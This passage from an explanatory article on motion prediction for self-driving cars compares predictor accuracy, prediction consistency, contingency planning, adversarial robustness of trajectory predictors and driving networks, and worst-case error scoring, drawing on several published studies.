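| Wayformer | 0.50 | 3.18 | 0.654, 7 | 0.837, 3 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.53 | 2.70 | 0.693, 5 | 0.836, 2 |
| MTR | 0.60 | 2.61 | 0.697, 6 | 0.818, 4 |
| AutoBot | 0.60 | 5.46 | 0.585, 7 | 0.790, 4 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 | 2.82 | 0.697, 8 | 0.850, 1 |
| AutoBot-Mini | 1.20 | 6.13 | 0.580, 7 | 0.805, 2 |
| Kinematic, six paths | 2.23 | 1.04 | 0.697, 9 | 0.748, 2 |

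(The kinematic predictor also has a version with a single path, which has an error of 3.89 metres and an inconsistency of 1.08. The published driving results do not separate the two versions.)

With the six learned predictors, the single-path planner caused 40 collisions in 300 drives. The contingency planner caused 16, and it had fewer collisions with every predictor. The single-path planner still caused 6 collisions in 50 drives when given perfect predictions, so better prediction could not have prevented those.

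Among the learned predictors, lower error made little visible difference. Wayformer had the lowest error, but MTR-Mini, fifth of the six, had the best score with the contingency planner. AutoBot-Mini had twice AutoBot's error but two fewer collisions. Differences of two or three collisions in 50 drives could easily be chance, so these results don't show that small models drive better than large ones. With the single-path planner, MTR-Mini had the same score as MTR and more collisions, although Bouzidi and colleagues write that MTR-Mini consistently drives better. Accuracy gains of 10 or 15 centimetres, which can decide leaderboard places, had no clear benefit here.

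The leaderboard error is also a poor guide to the error in difficult scenes. Wayformer's minADE6 was 0.57 metres across all of nuPlan's validation data and 0.87 metres in the chosen difficult scenes.

### Accuracy and consistency

Predictor benchmarks usually test one forecast per scene, but a car makes a new forecast several times a second. To measure how steady these forecasts are, Bouzidi and colleagues compared each predicted end point with the position predicted for the same moment in the next forecast, then divided the difference by the road user's speed. If the prediction for a car travelling at 10 m/s jumps by 5 metres, the inconsistency is 0.5.

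They then plotted the average driving score of each predictor and planner against final displacement error, negative log-likelihood and inconsistency. They fitted a straight line to each plot and used a t-test to check whether its slope differed from zero. For final displacement error, they repeated the test without the kinematic and perfect predictors, since a few extreme points can determine the slope.

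Inconsistency mattered more for the single-path planner than for the contingency planner. In a rough check using the table's six learned predictors, the correlation between inconsistency and driving score is −0.98 for the single-path planner and −0.80 for the contingency planner. For minADE6, the correlations are −0.61 and −0.40, and both are close to zero without AutoBot-Mini.

This evidence is suggestive but thin, because the two versions of AutoBot account for most of the pattern. They also had the worst negative log-likelihoods, so their trouble could come from poor probabilities as much as from unsteady paths. The two problems are probably connected. If a predictor gives "turn" 51% and "go straight" 49%, a tiny change in the input can reverse their order, and a planner that uses only the most likely path must then change its plan. In one published example, the predictions kept jumping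 between behaviours, which made the car drive jerkily.

### Why a contingency plan tolerates errors

Suppose the self-driving car is moving at 15 m/s and another car is 20 metres ahead in the next lane, moving at 10 m/s. The predictor gives a 60% chance that the other car will stay in its lane and a 40% chance that it will cut in. The single-path planner ignores the 40% and keeps its speed.

If the other car does cut in, the self-driving car has to slow to 10 m/s, and it should keep a gap of at least 5 metres. Braking at once would require a deceleration of only 0.8 m/s², but waiting 2 seconds would raise this to 2.5 m/s², and waiting 2.5 seconds would raise it to 5 m/s², which is hard braking. The contingency planner makes one plan for each possibility but requires all of them to begin with the same few steps. The car can then keep its speed only while gentle braking would still work. By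 the end of that time, it will probably be clear what the other driver is doing.

This planner needs one of the predicted paths to be roughly right, but not necessarily the one the predictor ranks highest. A change in ranking also has less effect on what the car does next, because every plan starts the same way. In Bouzidi and colleagues' simulations, the planner drove well until the best predicted path's average error during a scene exceeded about 1.3 metres. With the kinematic predictor, it still had few collisions but scored lowest of all.

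These tests measure tolerance of ordinary prediction errors. The researchers did not add noise to the tracks or attack them, and the other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. A real driver might have braked to avoid some collisions, or taken advantage of a hesitant car.

### What caution costs

With the learned predictors, the contingency planner averaged 8.2 m/s, 12% slower than the single-path planner's 9.3 m/s. It took about 14 seconds longer per kilometre. The ride was also a little less smooth, with average jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, about 30% higher.

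With perfect predictions, the contingency planner was only 0.6 m/s slower than the single-path planner, instead of 1.1 m/s, so part of the lost speed comes from the planner's design and part from imperfect predictions. The contingency planner averaged 8.6 m/s with perfect predictions, between 8.1 and 8.4 m/s with learned ones and 7.9 m/s with kinematic ones. A more accurate predictor might help a cautious planner mainly by letting it drive faster.

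Caution can also go too far. A planner that prepares for the worst thing every pedestrian could do would hardly move in a city. Zhao and Soatto (2025), in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions*, propose a compromise that leaves the predictor's training alone. They train a diffusion model, which generates paths by gradually removing noise, on normal behaviour. When the planner considers a plan, they steer the same model towards paths that would collide with it. The planner then calculates the plan's expected cost over a mixture of normal and adversarial predictions:

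expected cost = (1 − w) × normal cost + w × adversarial cost

Here w is the weight of the adversarial predictions. The next table gives invented costs for a car approaching a pedestrian on the kerb.

| Plan | Normal cost | Adversarial cost | Expected, w = 1% | Expected, w = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0 | 100 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Slow down | 2 | 10 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Stop | 10 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.5 |

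A planner based only on the worst case would always stop the car. With the mixture, the car keeps its speed if w is below about 2%, slows down if w is between 2% and 44%, and stops if w is higher. Zhao and Soatto contrast this approach with risk measures that give little or no weight to normal, low-cost behaviour, and with hard safety constraints, which may not suit every situation. They report that their method was effective in scenes with jaywalkers and in one with a red-light violation.

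An engineer could change w without retraining the predictor, so adjusting the balance this way takes less computation than adversarial training. However, it guards against unexpected behaviour more than against faulty inputs. If the tracker places the pedestrian 2 metres from their true position, the normal and adversarial paths both start from the wrong place.

### Collisions under attack

Unlike cautious planning, RobustTraj changes the predictor itself to make it less sensitive to attack. Cao and colleagues tested whether this also prevents collisions. They connected AgentFormer to a planner that generates candidate paths along the road and then optimises the car's motion. The attacker's car could deviate from its recorded track by up to 1 metre. Because the planner makes a new decision at every step, the attacker had to find one track that misled the predictor many times in a row. The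 search therefore added up the prediction errors over successive frames.

With the ordinary AgentFormer, the car collided in 10 scenes. With the version trained by RobustTraj, it collided in none. *CoRL'22 RobustTraj Rebuttal*, the researchers' reply to reviewers, explains that they generated only 10 scenes because the attack takes so long to compute, and that all 10 led to collisions. The result is striking, but zero collisions in 10 scenes is compatible with a true collision rate as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

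Cao and colleagues don't give a comparable count of collisions without an attack, so their test cannot show whether the 3% rise in clean error makes ordinary driving less safe. They report how often the predicted paths left the road, but not how often the car itself did.

| Training | Off-road predictions, clean | Under a 1-metre attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4% | 30% |
| Standard adversarial | 6% | 22% |
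| RobustTraj | 4% | 7% |

The reply to reviewers adds a test on accident-prone scenes that another team's method generated. The dangerous driving in these scenes is real behaviour rather than an error in the track. RobustTraj lowered the average error from 3.37 to 2.45 metres and the share of off-road predictions from 17% to 11%, so its training seems to help with some abnormal behaviour too.

An attack can increase prediction error more than it affects the plan. In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) found that attacks with realistic vehicle motion raised standard prediction errors by more than 50% and errors on planning-aware measures by more than 37%. In simulation, the attacks could still make the car drive off the road or into other vehicles.

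### When robust training makes driving worse

Results for networks that steer directly from camera images are much less encouraging. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) found in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* that a small robot performed best with ordinary training, even though adversarial patterns could make it crash. Networks with guaranteed resistance to those patterns did significantly worse in normal use.

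They argue that average accuracy is not enough to evaluate a robot because the timing and location of errors also matter. A transient error affects one input but not similar ones. A systematic error affects every input, and a conditional error affects one kind of input, such as images taken at night. For example, a network might misjudge the curvature of the road by 0.002 per metre while the car travels at 15 m/s. An error lasting a tenth of a second would move the car about 13 centimetres sideways over the next 3 seconds, while one lasting the whole 3 seconds would move it 2 metres, enough to leave the lane. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that training a network to meet a worst-case limit on some inputs tends to concentrate errors in the remaining ones.

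In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested whether newer methods had solved the problem. They trained networks to estimate the curvature of the road from a camera, then let them drive in a simulator. They tried larger networks, a vision transformer, smoother activation functions, stronger limits on weights, and a method called AWP that also perturbs the network's own parameters during training. The attacks used in training changed each pixel by between 1 and 8 brightness levels. They ran 400 drives for each combination, half in summer and winter conditions like those in training and half in autumn or at night. A drive counted as a crash if the car left the road.

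Most networks with ordinary training completed all 200 summer and winter drives without a crash. No network trained against the larger attacks could drive safely, although the larger network and the vision transformer did better than the rest. Adversarial training also made driving worse in the unfamiliar conditions, especially in autumn, so robustness to small pixel changes evidently did not carry over to a change of season.

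The team concludes that the loss in accuracy is still an order of magnitude greater than the gain in robustness. The driving test cannot establish this, because nobody attacked the images while the cars were driving, so it measured only the loss. In the team's other tests, the balance depended on the task. With ordinary training, a network that recognises hand gestures had 94.1% accuracy on new images and 0.8% under attack. The largest transformer, trained with AWP, reached 88.9% on new images and 89.7% under attack (on a separate set of images), which is a reasonable trade unless attacks are very rare. For a robot that navigates by lidar, earlier trials had suggested that it needed at least 80% accuracy. A guarantee that it would never drive into an obstacle lowered accuracy from about 85% to at most 79%, and the strictest version lowered it to about 54%.

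These findings are compatible with RobustTraj's. Cao and colleagues counted collisions only under attack, whereas Lechner and colleagues counted crashes only without one. RobustTraj's training includes clean tracks, while the driving networks trained mainly against attacked images. The attacker could also alter far more numbers in a camera image, which contains 23,040, than in a short list of positions. Finally, a planner between a trajectory predictor and the steering can leave enough room for a small error to do no harm, a protection that a network steering directly lacks.

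### Scoring the worst cases

Closed-loop tests are slow, so better ways to score predictors on recorded data would also be useful. *Differentiable Semantic Meta-Learning Framework for Long-Tail Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (Rao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports each predictor's average error alongside its error on its own worst cases. The paper introduces SAML, a predictor designed for rare situations, and compares it with five others on nuScenes. The table gives the average displacement error, in metres, of the best of five predicted paths.

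| Model | All cases | Worst 5% | Worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 1.15 | 4.78 | 7.84 |
| SAML | 1.18 | 4.21 | 6.21 |
| LAformer | 1.19 | 4.90 | 8.19 |
| QEANet | 1.20 | 4.55 | 7.55 |
| AMD | 1.23 | 4.62 | 7.50 |
| PGP | 1.28 | 5.02 | 8.86 |

MTR has the lowest average error but comes fourth on the worst 1% of cases. Outside the worst 5% of cases, its average error works out at 0.96 metres, compared with 1.02 for SAML. Choosing SAML over MTR therefore adds an average of 6 centimetres of error in those cases but removes 57 centimetres in the worst 5%. The average over all cases shows only a 3-centimetre advantage for MTR.

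SAML estimates how unusual a situation is from signs such as sudden changes in speed, sharp curves and short times to collision. It also compares each situation with stored examples of different kinds of motion. If none matches closely, it gives more weight to the rare kinds, so that it doesn't simply predict the most common manoeuvre. Without this last step, the error on the worst 1% rises from 6.21 to 7.89 metres and the overall average from 1.18 to 1.33, so within this model, better handling of rare cases did not reduce average accuracy.

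SAML can still wrongly predict whether a car will drive forwards or reverse. In one scene, a car reversed along a two-way road, but SAML predicted that it would drive forwards. In another, a car stood at an angle, as if about to back into a parking space. SAML predicted that it would reverse, but the car moved forwards slightly to adjust its position.

Each model is scored on its own worst cases, so the scores do not depend on which situations one particular model finds hard. But they still measure errors in metres, so a 6-metre error about a car pulling away on an empty road can count among the worst 1%, while a 1-metre error that makes the model miss a car cutting in will not.
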